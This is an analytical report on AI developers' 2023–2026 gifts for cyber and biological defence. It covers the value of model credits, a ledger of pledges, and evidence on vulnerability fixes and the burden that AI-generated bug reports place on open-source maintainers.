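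The OpenAI Foundation's cash grants don't use the company's money. Nor did the company donate the Foundation's stake, since the nonprofit came first and created the business. When OpenAI gives away credits, however, the company bears the computing costs and may lose sales, which affects all its shareholders.

The Foundation must also use its wealth for its charitable purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks) benefits humanity, so it could not keep the money for investors. But no known law requires it to spend any particular amount on biological or cyber defence, so the SecureBio grant meets the legal test for voluntary funding.

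The Foundation's funding is less dependable than an ordinary endowment because it comes from a stake in OpenAI. At the 2025 valuation, the $25 billion commitment equals about 19% of that stake, but it would equal about 38% if OpenAI's shares lost half their value. A serious attack or accident involving AI could cause such a fall, leaving the Foundation with less to give when defenders needed more. The Foundation also has a financial incentive to dislike safety measures that would slow OpenAI down, because its wealth rises with the company's value.

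On balance, the Foundation's grants should be listed separately from the developers' total, because they are poor evidence of what developers in general will give. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta have no nonprofit parent with a stake of this size, so they could not copy the arrangement. The grants are still real gifts, and the one to SecureBio is larger than all the cash that AI developers promised open-source foundations in 2026.

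### OpenAI's own biodefence programme

OpenAI itself has mainly given access to its technology. In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which uses GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model available only to approved users. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* to sponsor use of the model by developers of defensive tools and to help them launch their products. Academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated teams, as well as companies with a public mission, can apply from anywhere in the world.

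Fourth Eon Biosecurity, an early recipient of OpenAI's help, screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do. Like Caltech's BioSentinel, this approach addresses a weakness in list-based checks. The help clearly counts as outside defence, though OpenAI gave no dollar value for it.

Other users may be paying customers, and only free or discounted access would count as giving. OpenAI offered US government bodies and their allies "trusted access" on a separate track, without promising to sponsor it. It described three organisations under that heading. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on treatments for new threats, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen enzymes, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak in central Africa caused by a strain that had no licensed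 vaccine.

In October, OpenAI extended sponsored access to university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). The offer covers life-science research in general, so most of it fails the purpose test.

The White House's budget request for 2027 would cut $356 million from the federal agency responsible for health emergencies and end a programme that prepares hospitals for disasters, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*. The request would spare the national medical stockpile and work on vaccines and treatments. If Congress agreed, the cut would be about 20 times the size of the SecureBio grant, and access to a better model would not replace hospital emergency planners.

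OpenAI has also given a little cash for biological defence. In August it chose 14 projects on the economic and social effects of AI to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits (Chalfant, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, 2026). One winner was the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers. A day later, *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (2026), from the Slovak news site Teraz.sk, reported OpenAI's support for research against AI-made biological weapons. The story was tagged with NTI's name, so it is probably about the same grant. NTI's share is not public, but an equal split would give it about $71,000 in cash, perhaps enough for one researcher for part of a year.

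### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24 the UK government announced a much larger project, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will be an independent nonprofit whose first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will work with the agencies responsible for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a headline figure of up to £300 million, in three equal parts:

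- £100 million in public money
- £100 million in compute (time on powerful processors) and model credits from OpenAI, with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense
- up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support from Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, also promised help but put no price on it.

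The two companies' shares may differ a good deal, although they look alike. Anthropic's share is a maximum and includes access and staff time, which are hard to price. OpenAI's is a fixed sum, partly in compute. Depending on the terms, the lab might be able to use the compute to run specialised biology models from other suppliers, whereas credits work only on the donor's own models. The split of the £100 million between compute and credits is not public.

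At face value, the £200 million in credits is worth roughly $260 million and would raise the two companies' announced total for cyber and biological defence from $1.17 billion to about $1.43 billion. The credits' actual value may differ. If OpenAI puts a value on Rosalind Biodefense, the lab's access should not be counted twice.

The government's third will have to pay for nearly everything else, including scientists' wages, buildings and experiments. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the announcement gave no period for the public money and named no director, site or start date. £100 million would be a large budget for a new laboratory over two years, but over ten it would be £10 million a year, and the lab might not have enough staff to use the companies' credits. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money, which could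 help.

The arrangement could also benefit OpenAI and Anthropic commercially. If the lab builds its tools around their models, it may have to become a customer when the credits run out. The lab will also help the UK's medicines regulator decide how to regulate drugs designed by AI, a field in which both companies have products. The lab's scientific advisory committee could reduce the risk of bias if most of its members have no ties to either company. The government has yet to announce who they are.

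### Gifts for research on AI itself

Two other commitments from the autumn count towards wider resilience but not towards the defence total. In November OpenAI promised $2 million to an international research network that studies AI's effects on children and how to protect them, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The terms are good for research into a donor's own product, because the researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results.

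The other commitment is far larger. Stan reported that in October Nvidia pledged $250 million in compute to AI safety research in the UK. Nvidia sells the chips that many developers use to train their models, so it profits from AI's growth whichever developer does best. Its pledge is more than 20 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised, and could let academics run experiments that only large companies can now afford. But the research is mainly about making AI models safer, so the pledge does not count as outside defence. Nvidia may also benefit commercially, because researchers who use its chips are likely to want more of them.

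## What is a dollar of model credits worth?

OpenAI and Anthropic have announced about $1.43 billion of help for cyber and biological defence. Nearly all of it is credits and other access, valued at prices the two companies set. Counting gifts from all developers since 2023, the announced total is about $1.45 billion. These gifts may be worth between $120 million and $1.25 billion to the people who receive them. Most of that range depends on how much defenders use of OpenAI's $1 billion.

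### Three values of one credit

Suppose a developer gives a water utility $100,000 in credits. Their list price is $100,000, which is what a paying customer would spend for the same use. The supply cost is what the developer spends on computing to provide them, plus any sales it loses by doing so. The cash equivalent is the amount of money the utility would find equally useful. If the utility would rather have $40,000 in cash, the credits are worth less than $40,000 to it.

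Supply cost measures what the credits cost the giver, and cash equivalent measures what they are worth to the recipient. Companies publish only the list price. None of these values measures the public benefit, which can be far larger. For example, a volunteer might be unwilling to pay to scan a program that protects millions of people.

### What $100 million buys

The amount of output a dollar of credits buys can change quickly, as it did for Glasswing's $100 million. Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output, so the full sum would have paid for 800 billion tokens. In June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at $50, and expected Glasswing members to find it comparable to the older model or somewhat stronger. At that price, the same $100 million would pay for 2 trillion tokens, so an unspent credit now bought 2.5 times as much output. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the November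 version costs $40.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Output that $100M buys | List price of 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $125 | 800 billion tokens | $100M |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | $50 | 2 trillion tokens | $40M |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $40 | 2.5 trillion tokens | $32M |

The larger amounts apply only if members could spend leftover credits on the newer models, which seems likely because Anthropic let them upgrade. Members got only the smaller amount for credits they used before June.

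The last column shows that a company giving away 800 billion tokens in April could call it a $100 million gift, but the same output would cost $32 million in November. The April price had also not been tested in the market, because only programme members could buy the model. A credit figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model, its price and the date.

Even the price per token can be a misleading measure of what credits buy. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic kept its base price the same but cut the charge for reusing material the model had already processed by 75%. Models often reread the same code during a long search for flaws. If reused material made up half of a defender's bill, the cut would reduce the bill by 37.5%, and the same credits would pay for 1.6 times as much work.

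Despite the November price cut, a dollar of credits may now buy less of some kinds of work. CloudZero, which sells tools for controlling cloud spending, reports that tokens for Fable 5.2 were 20% cheaper than for Fable 5.1. But independent testers found that each task cost about twice as much at the highest effort setting, so the newer model must have used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens per task. Some of the extra work was probably useful. Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 89.6% on Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. The cost per flaw confirmed and fixed would be a better measure than the cost per token or task, but neither company publishes it.

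### What credits cost the giver

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing are the best public evidence of what it costs a developer to supply model credits. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.956 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the financial research firm Sacra. That is 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, which probably overstates the average cost of running existing models because it includes the cost of training new ones.

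These costs change quickly. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) calculates that Anthropic earned 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Its computing cost per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.50 to 48 cents, before rising again in the third quarter.

Other estimates leave out training. OpenAI's cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running its models, was $3.5 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 61 cents per dollar, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), which relies on The Information's account of company documents. Before Anthropic's public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44%, which implies a cost of 56 cents. The 85% margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would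 give the lowest cost, 15 cents, but it must leave out most of what Anthropic spends on computing.

On these figures, $100 million of Anthropic credits would cost the company between $15 million and $58 million if recipients used them all. The true cost could fall outside that range because the estimates are averages over everything a company sells, and a restricted security model may be unusually expensive to run. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, add that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them, so outsiders cannot work out what a credit used there costs Anthropic.

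Supply cost also depends on whether the giver has spare machines. An extra token costs little more than electricity if machines are idle, but may cost well above the company's average if it must rent more. Anthropic stated in its filing that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on short-term computing at $5 billion for the quarter.

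If the company cannot get more machines, a free user displaces a paying one, and $100 million of credits can cost it up to $100 million in lost sales. Anthropic was short of capacity when it launched Fable 5 in June. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for only about two weeks, then charge separately for it until it had enough computing power. The credits that members used that month may have cost Anthropic much more than the average figures suggest.

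A developer may get some of this cost back through later sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that the programme puts OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. At Anthropic's third-quarter average, $100,000 of credits costs about $58,000 to supply. If the recipient then spent $100,000 a year as a customer, Anthropic would have $42,000 a year left after computing costs and would recover the cost of the gift in about 17 months.

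Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total. Utilities are unlikely to increase their spending as software companies do, but a few large recipients that become paying customers could cover the cost of many free users. Later sales reduce the giver's net cost without making the original help any less useful.

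### What credits are worth to the recipient

A developer could measure the cash equivalent of credits by offering some applicants a choice between $100,000 in credits and a smaller sum in cash, and varying the cash at random. The sum at which half of them prefer the cash would be a good estimate of what the credits are worth to a typical recipient. No developer appears to have tried this, so any figure has to rest on indirect evidence.

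Foreign aid provides some evidence of what restricted funding is worth. Governments sometimes give "tied aid", which the receiving country must spend with suppliers from the donor country. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, has found that tying raises the cost of goods and services by 15% to 30%. A tied dollar therefore buys what 77 to 87 cents would buy on the open market.

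Model credits are more restrictive than tied aid, because they work only on the giver's own products, while a country receiving tied aid can usually choose among several suppliers. So 87 cents is a reasonable upper estimate of what a dollar of credits is worth to a recipient that could not otherwise afford the service.

A lower estimate is 50 cents per dollar of credits. People use free credits for some work they would have paid almost full price for and for other work that is barely worth the trouble. The estimate assumes that the value of those uses is spread evenly between zero and the list price.

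Lack of staff can reduce the value further. $100,000 in credits would pay for at least five searches of a thousand runs each, at the cost of Anthropic's search of OpenBSD. Suppose each search produced 40 findings and an engineer needed four hours to check each finding. The utility would need 800 hours, or 20 weeks of one person's time, before any repairs began. At $100 an hour, the checking alone would cost $80,000. As The Next Web noted, a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers. Such a recipient might sensibly leave most of its credits unused.

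### What accountants and tax authorities would count

US accounting rules for nonprofits offer a partial guide. A nonprofit records donated goods at fair value, roughly the price that willing parties would agree on in an ordinary sale. Since 2021 it has also had to show gifts in kind separately from cash and explain how it valued them. It records donated labour only in certain cases, for example when the work takes specialist skills, the person doing it has them, and the nonprofit would otherwise have had to pay for it.

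Fair value would usually be close to what customers pay, which may be below the list price. Anthropic specifies on its rate card that promotional prices are not list prices. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A recipient that could have got a discount should value its credits at the discounted price.

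Under the same accounting rules, a nonprofit records a conditional promise only once it has met the condition. Until then, the donor may withdraw the money. It is sensible to treat a programme that has only invited applications the same way.

US tax law is stricter with donors. A company that gives away its own goods can usually deduct only what they cost it, and it can't deduct the market value of donated services at all. For goods that help infants or people who are ill or needy, it may deduct the cost plus half the difference between cost and market value, up to twice the cost. This formula would give 79 cents for a dollar of credits that costs 58 cents to supply. But model credits look more like services than goods, so the donor probably couldn't deduct their list price.

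### From the announced sum to the gift

If few state and local governments applied, Anthropic could give them $3 million and still keep its promise of up to $15 million. Unused credits cost the giver almost nothing and help nobody.

Time limits increase the amount that goes unused. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, while Anthropic's Glasswing credits covered a "research preview" without a published end date. A deadline can encourage a busy utility to start work before attackers reach it. But it can also lead recipients to run low-value scans, and it stops them from waiting for a cheaper model. A Glasswing member that saved its credits from April to June could have bought 2.5 times as much output.

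Credits to companies that could pay need a different adjustment. If a bank would have bought $1 million of access anyway, credits with a list price of $1 million save it $1 million in cash but add no protection for anyone. Ten of Glasswing's 11 launch partners were large companies. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also finance Anthropic, distribute its models and sell it computing power, so gifts to them are hard to separate from ordinary business.

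Discounts can produce even larger figures. OpenAI waived its $15 monthly licence fee for US governments for 27 months and estimated the eligible workforce at 23 million people. If all of them signed up, the waived fees would total $9.3 billion at list price, more than nine times the Daybreak pledge. Most of those people would never have bought a licence. The OECD avoids a similar problem with aid loans by counting only the part that amounts to a gift.

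The Next Web noted that OpenAI has not published the discount behind its $1 billion figure, and that the figure therefore doesn't show how much recipients benefit. If $1 billion is the full price of the access and recipients pay half, as governments do for Daybreak Blue, the gift is only $500 million.

### The ledger

The table below lists company gifts since 2023 that have a stated or estimable value. The adjusted figures estimate the cash equivalent of help that adds to outside defence. They rest on these assumptions:

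- **Use.** The high figure assumes that recipients use every credit. The low one assumes that specialist organisations use half, and that governments, utilities and the new UK laboratory use a fifth. The fifth comes from Daybreak: if each of its 2,000 approved organisations used $100,000, they would use $200 million of the $1 billion.
- **Worth.** Each dollar of credits that recipients use is worth 87 cents to them in the high figure and 50 cents in the low one.
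- **Ability to pay.** The high figure removes a fifth of Glasswing's credits, which is roughly the ten large companies' equal share. The low one removes half.
- **Discounts.** The low figure for Daybreak assumes that recipients pay half of the $1 billion themselves.
- **Cash.** Cash counts in full in the high figure. The low one counts half of the gifts to Python and Apache, which also pay for general work, and only International IDEA's equal share of the election fund. It leaves out the Caltech and NTI grants, whose size is uncertain.
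- **Mixed programmes.** OpenAI's 2023 fund could pay cash or credits, so the high figure treats it as cash and the low one as credits. The cash share of GitHub's fund is an estimate from its terms.

All sums are in millions of dollars. The $2.5 million in Glasswing cash for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF appears once, as part of the March 2026 pool.

| Company programme | Cash | Credits and mixed help, as announced | Low adjusted | High adjusted | Known paid or used |
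|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity grants, 2023 | – | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | Unknown |
| Microsoft and Google to Alpha-Omega, 2023 | 5 | – | 5 | 5 | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, election fund, 2024 | 2 | – | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Biosecurity grants to Caltech and NTI, 2025–26 | Up to 0.7 | Up to 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | Unknown |
| Anthropic to Python and Apache, 2026 | 3 | – | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Five corporate groups to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, 2026 | 12.5 | – | 12.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
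| GitHub, Secure Open Source Fund, 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 4.9 | Unknown |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity grants, 2026 | – | 10 | 2.5 | 8.7 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Glasswing credits, 2026 | – | Up to 100 | 12.5 | 69.6 | Some, amount unknown |
| Anthropic, state and local governments, 2026 | – | Up to 15 | 1.5 | 13.1 | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund, 2026 | – | 35 | 8.8 | 30.5 | Unknown |
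| OpenAI, help for attacked water systems, 2026 | – | Up to 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Some, amount unknown |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, 2026 | – | 1,000 | 50 | 870 | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, UK AI Biosecurity Lab, 2026 | – | Up to 260 | 26 | 226.2 | Unknown |
| **Total** | **23.7** | **1,427** | **123** | **1,248** | **4.5** |

Daybreak accounts for almost three-quarters of the gap between the low and high totals. Without it, the range would be $73 million to $378 million. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how much credit defenders have used and how much of their own money they have paid.

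Cash makes up less than 2% of the announced total but about a sixth of the low adjusted total. Its share rises because the low case assumes that most credits go unused and that the rest are worth half their list price.

If recipients used all of the credits and mixed help, the developers would spend about $210 million to $870 million, at 15 to 61 cents per dollar. The cost would be higher if the developers had to turn away paying customers, and much lower if most credits went unused.

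Even the high total leaves out Anthropic's OSS Scanner, OpenAI's Patch the Planet and Rosalind Biodefense programmes, and Google's free testing of open-source software, because they have no published value. The table also omits Google's and Meta's payments to fact-checkers, because there is no complete total for them and Meta's partly bought a service.

The OpenAI Foundation's money should be counted separately. It comes to $17.2 million if only the SecureBio grant counts, or about $65 million if biological and cyber defence receive half of the planned AI resilience grants. It is all cash, so it needs no adjustment for list prices or unused credits, but the Foundation has not published how much it has paid out.

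Donors or recipients have confirmed payment of about $4.5 million of the companies' gifts, all in cash. That is 0.3% of what developers have announced. Developers and foundations have surely paid out more, and defenders have used some credits, but no company has published a dollar figure for credits used in any of these programmes.

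## What has the giving achieved?

AI developers' cyber programmes have led to roughly 1,150 fixes in open-source software, according to counts published by the companies and their partners. The programmes have found many more flaws, but most still need to be checked or repaired. No published study appears to have tested whether the programmes have reduced successful attacks.

### From discovery to installation

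A flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the program install a fix. Model credits help most with the early steps.

| Step | What credits can speed up | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Almost all of the search | Choosing what to scan |
| Triage | Reproducing a flaw, removing obvious duplicates | Judging whether the flaw matters in practice |
| Report | Writing a first draft | Reading it and answering questions |
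| Fix | Drafting and testing a patch | Making sure it removes the cause and breaks nothing else |
| Release | Very little | Agreeing on timing with companies that use the program |
| Installation | Very little | Testing the update and installing it on each system |

The PHP flaws of October 2026 went through all of these steps. According to OpenAI's October post, also headed *Patch the Planet*, Calif, a firm that had received OpenAI's credits, used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two critical flaws. The security company Wiz found both independently. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites that had not yet updated. The whole effort took about two months.

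Cash mattered at least as much as credits. According to OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), follow-up work from a 2024 audit funded by a German government agency found early signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. A safe fix then required difficult choices about compatibility and third-party extensions, and PHP could do this work quickly because it had engineers whose work was funded. Even then, the release protected only the servers whose operators installed it. In October, Poireault's magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

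A model can draft a fix, but an expert still has to check it. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both had a low success rate, and some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer can't know in advance which drafts to trust.

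### Glasswing's results

In May 2026, about six weeks after Glasswing's launch, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. This is Glasswing's largest figure and the hardest to check, and Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. Some partners and testers gave more detail. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

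Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are much better documented. The table compares its May update with its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May column covers only flaws that Anthropic's model, a reviewer or a maintainer rated high or critical, while the November column covers all severities, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

| Stage | May 22, high or critical | November 2, all severities |
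|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. People had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic had forwarded fewer than a third of the flaws its reviewers confirmed to maintainers. Anthropic gave limited capacity as one reason for holding flaws back, though some were already known or not worth fixing. It sent maintainers the other 3,225 reports without outside review, which is why the total number reported is so close to the number confirmed.

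The 12% will probably rise, because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic's public ledger of findings grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks, but that average can only include patched flaws, so it doesn't indicate how long the rest will take.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, considers these results a failure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic counts 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to the ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed". Anthropic's figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. It is the better measure of repairs,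 although maintainers might have made some of them without Anthropic's help.

The number of duplicates rose from two to about 1,670 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck was also wrong to take the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates, which means it had sent some maintainers the same flaw more than once. This is arguably worse for the maintainers than being second to find a flaw would be for Anthropic.

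VulnCheck has a better case against the accuracy figure. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that includes flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and it is weak evidence about the 83% of candidates that nobody has reviewed. The severity ratings are another weakness. Cornelißen repeats an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Inflated ratings make maintainers drop other work for flaws that could have waited.

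Companies with their own engineers have patched vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects. Business customers used Anthropic's Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these firms fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

### Programmes that pay for checking and repair

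OpenAI's Patch the Planet gives each project a model and an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm, who spends a week on the code and writes patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the engineers manually review every security issue the models find before a maintainer sees it, because the models produce many false alarms. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects. The programme has since grown to 72 codebases. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reports 2,055 issues found so far. The engineers have written patches for 679 of these, and maintainers have accepted 472. That averages between six and seven accepted patches per codebase, a good result for a week's work. But even with paid help,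 two-thirds of the issues still have no patch.

The maintainers quoted on that page are very positive. One received reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, and the reports were of higher quality than any others that year. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, so maintainers who had a bad experience are unlikely to appear, but the high rate of accepted patches suggests that most of the work was useful.

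GitHub and Microsoft checked findings even more thoroughly in their pilot of November 2026. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes how they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports:

1. A Microsoft model scanned six projects, including the image editor ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.
2. GitHub's security team removed duplicates.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the remaining flaws by hand and worked out how to fix them, taking about two days per project.
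4. GitHub and Microsoft sent each maintainer private reports with the suggested fixes.

By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of those fixes in official releases. The other 41 fixes had yet to reach ordinary users.

The checking saved the maintainers a lot of work. An ImageMagick maintainer said it used to take 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a report. At that rate, even 2,000 raw findings would take at least 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The researchers spent less time than that. Their total was 12 working days if the two days per project were the team's combined effort, or 84 if all seven people worked both days. At $100 an hour, the manual checking cost about $100 to $700 per report.

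| Programme | Projects | Flaws or issues | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 680 | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet | 72 | 2,055 found | 472 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 6 | 99 reported | 55 | 56% |

The share of flaws fixed rises with the amount of human help, as one would expect if people's time limits how many get fixed. However, the programmes differ in other ways. GitHub and Microsoft picked six projects that had already received money and security training from GitHub's fund, and those projects may fix flaws unusually quickly. Many of Anthropic's reports were only a few weeks old, so there had been little time to act on them. A fair comparison would assign similar projects to each kind of help at random.

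Alpha-Omega's resident engineers work on whatever their host projects need, so their results are harder to express as a share. Alpha-Omega's projection for a full six-month period is about 7,300 findings "validated, triaged or remediated", work with projects on about 2,500 occasions, 380 requests for help from maintainers, and 570 guides, advisories and reusable procedures. The projected findings work out to about 11 per week for each of the programme's 26 engineers, which is plausible.

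These figures are unaudited projections from two-week surveys of the engineers. In the largest figure, rejecting a false report counts the same as repairing a critical flaw, so a separate count of repairs would be more useful.

Firmer evidence comes from one of the host projects, Drupal, a system for building websites. According to Alpha-Omega, it issued 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years combined. Funded engineers helped Drupal's volunteers cope with the extra reports. The rise was mostly due to AI finding more flaws, but without the engineers many of those flaws would probably still be waiting to be handled. AI developers can claim only part of the credit, since Alpha-Omega has other donors.

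Google has also contributed repairs directly. It says its CodeMender agent supplied 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, a figure Zorz repeats.

### The burden on maintainers

AI tools have also made maintainers' work harder. OpenSSL's security messages rose almost eightfold, and curl stopped paying for bug reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of duplicate reports, according to Poireault.

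Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimates in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that popular projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. Many senders can't answer a maintainer's questions because an AI agent did the work.

Better reports can take longer to reject. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) describes a report of nearly 4,000 words to QEMU, a program that runs one computer system inside another. After a long read, the developers could see that corrupted data might make the program stop, but they would need a specialist to decide whether this was a serious problem. Another person submitted 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes.

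AI developers' giving did not start this flood of reports. QEMU's reports began to climb around March, before Glasswing launched, and anyone with a subscription to a good model can scan open-source code. But credits may add to the flood, because if a company gives the same model to 50 organisations that all depend on the same programs, several will probably find the same flaws.

Unchecked reports add most directly to maintainers' work. Of the 45 reports that Anthropic sent to curl, Stenberg had published 34 by early November, according to VulnCheck and Poireault (2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were undecided. Curl had therefore rejected 76% of the reports it had judged, while Anthropic's outside reviewers rejected about 6%. The curl sample is small, and the project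 is unusually well tested, which leaves fewer real flaws to find. Still, the gap suggests that checked reports are much more useful to maintainers than unchecked ones.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends its unchecked reports only for projects that already keep up with verified reports, so the service can do little for the projects with the fewest people.

Better models could reduce the burden on maintainers. Anthropic reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. More accurate models produce fewer false alarms, and they could sort reports and draft patches for maintainers. But they also find more real flaws. If a model halves its false alarms and doubles its real findings, maintainers may have more work, though it will be more worthwhile.

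Shared clearing houses would help more with duplicates. If ten researchers report the same flaw, a clearing house can combine their reports so that the maintainer reads only one. The US government's Gold Eagle programme plans such a service for open-source software and critical infrastructure companies. The Treasury, the Department of Defense and the national cybersecurity agency are expected to take part. The Linux Foundation announced its own effort, Akrites, in June. It was one of at least five industry projects launched within two months to help with the backlog.

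Neither appears to have published results yet. A clearing house will also need its own skilled staff, or the queue will move from the maintainers to the clearing house. Gold Eagle has to find these staff within the government's existing resources. Researchers would also have to use the clearing house, and those who want public credit for a discovery may prefer to contact the project directly.

### Have there been fewer attacks?

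Most figures in this section come from the companies that gave help or the organisations that received it. The figures cover outputs, such as flaws found or patches written, and are based on different definitions of success. Independent totals are hard to get because each open-source project keeps its own records.

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are easier to check than most. For each flaw it reports or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a code computed from the flaw's details. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them. Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to wait, because details of an unpatched flaw help attackers. The hashes are a reasonable compromise, although they can't show whether a flaw was serious.

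Some other claims are much harder for outsiders to check. *Java library vulnerabilities* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Lightwell, a paid service from IBM and Red Hat, has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. The companies have not named the libraries or disclosed how severe the flaws were. Outsiders also cannot check the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found.

Anthropic has published one example of a prevented crime. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. That is a benefit, but one success that Anthropic chose to publish can't show how often the model helps.

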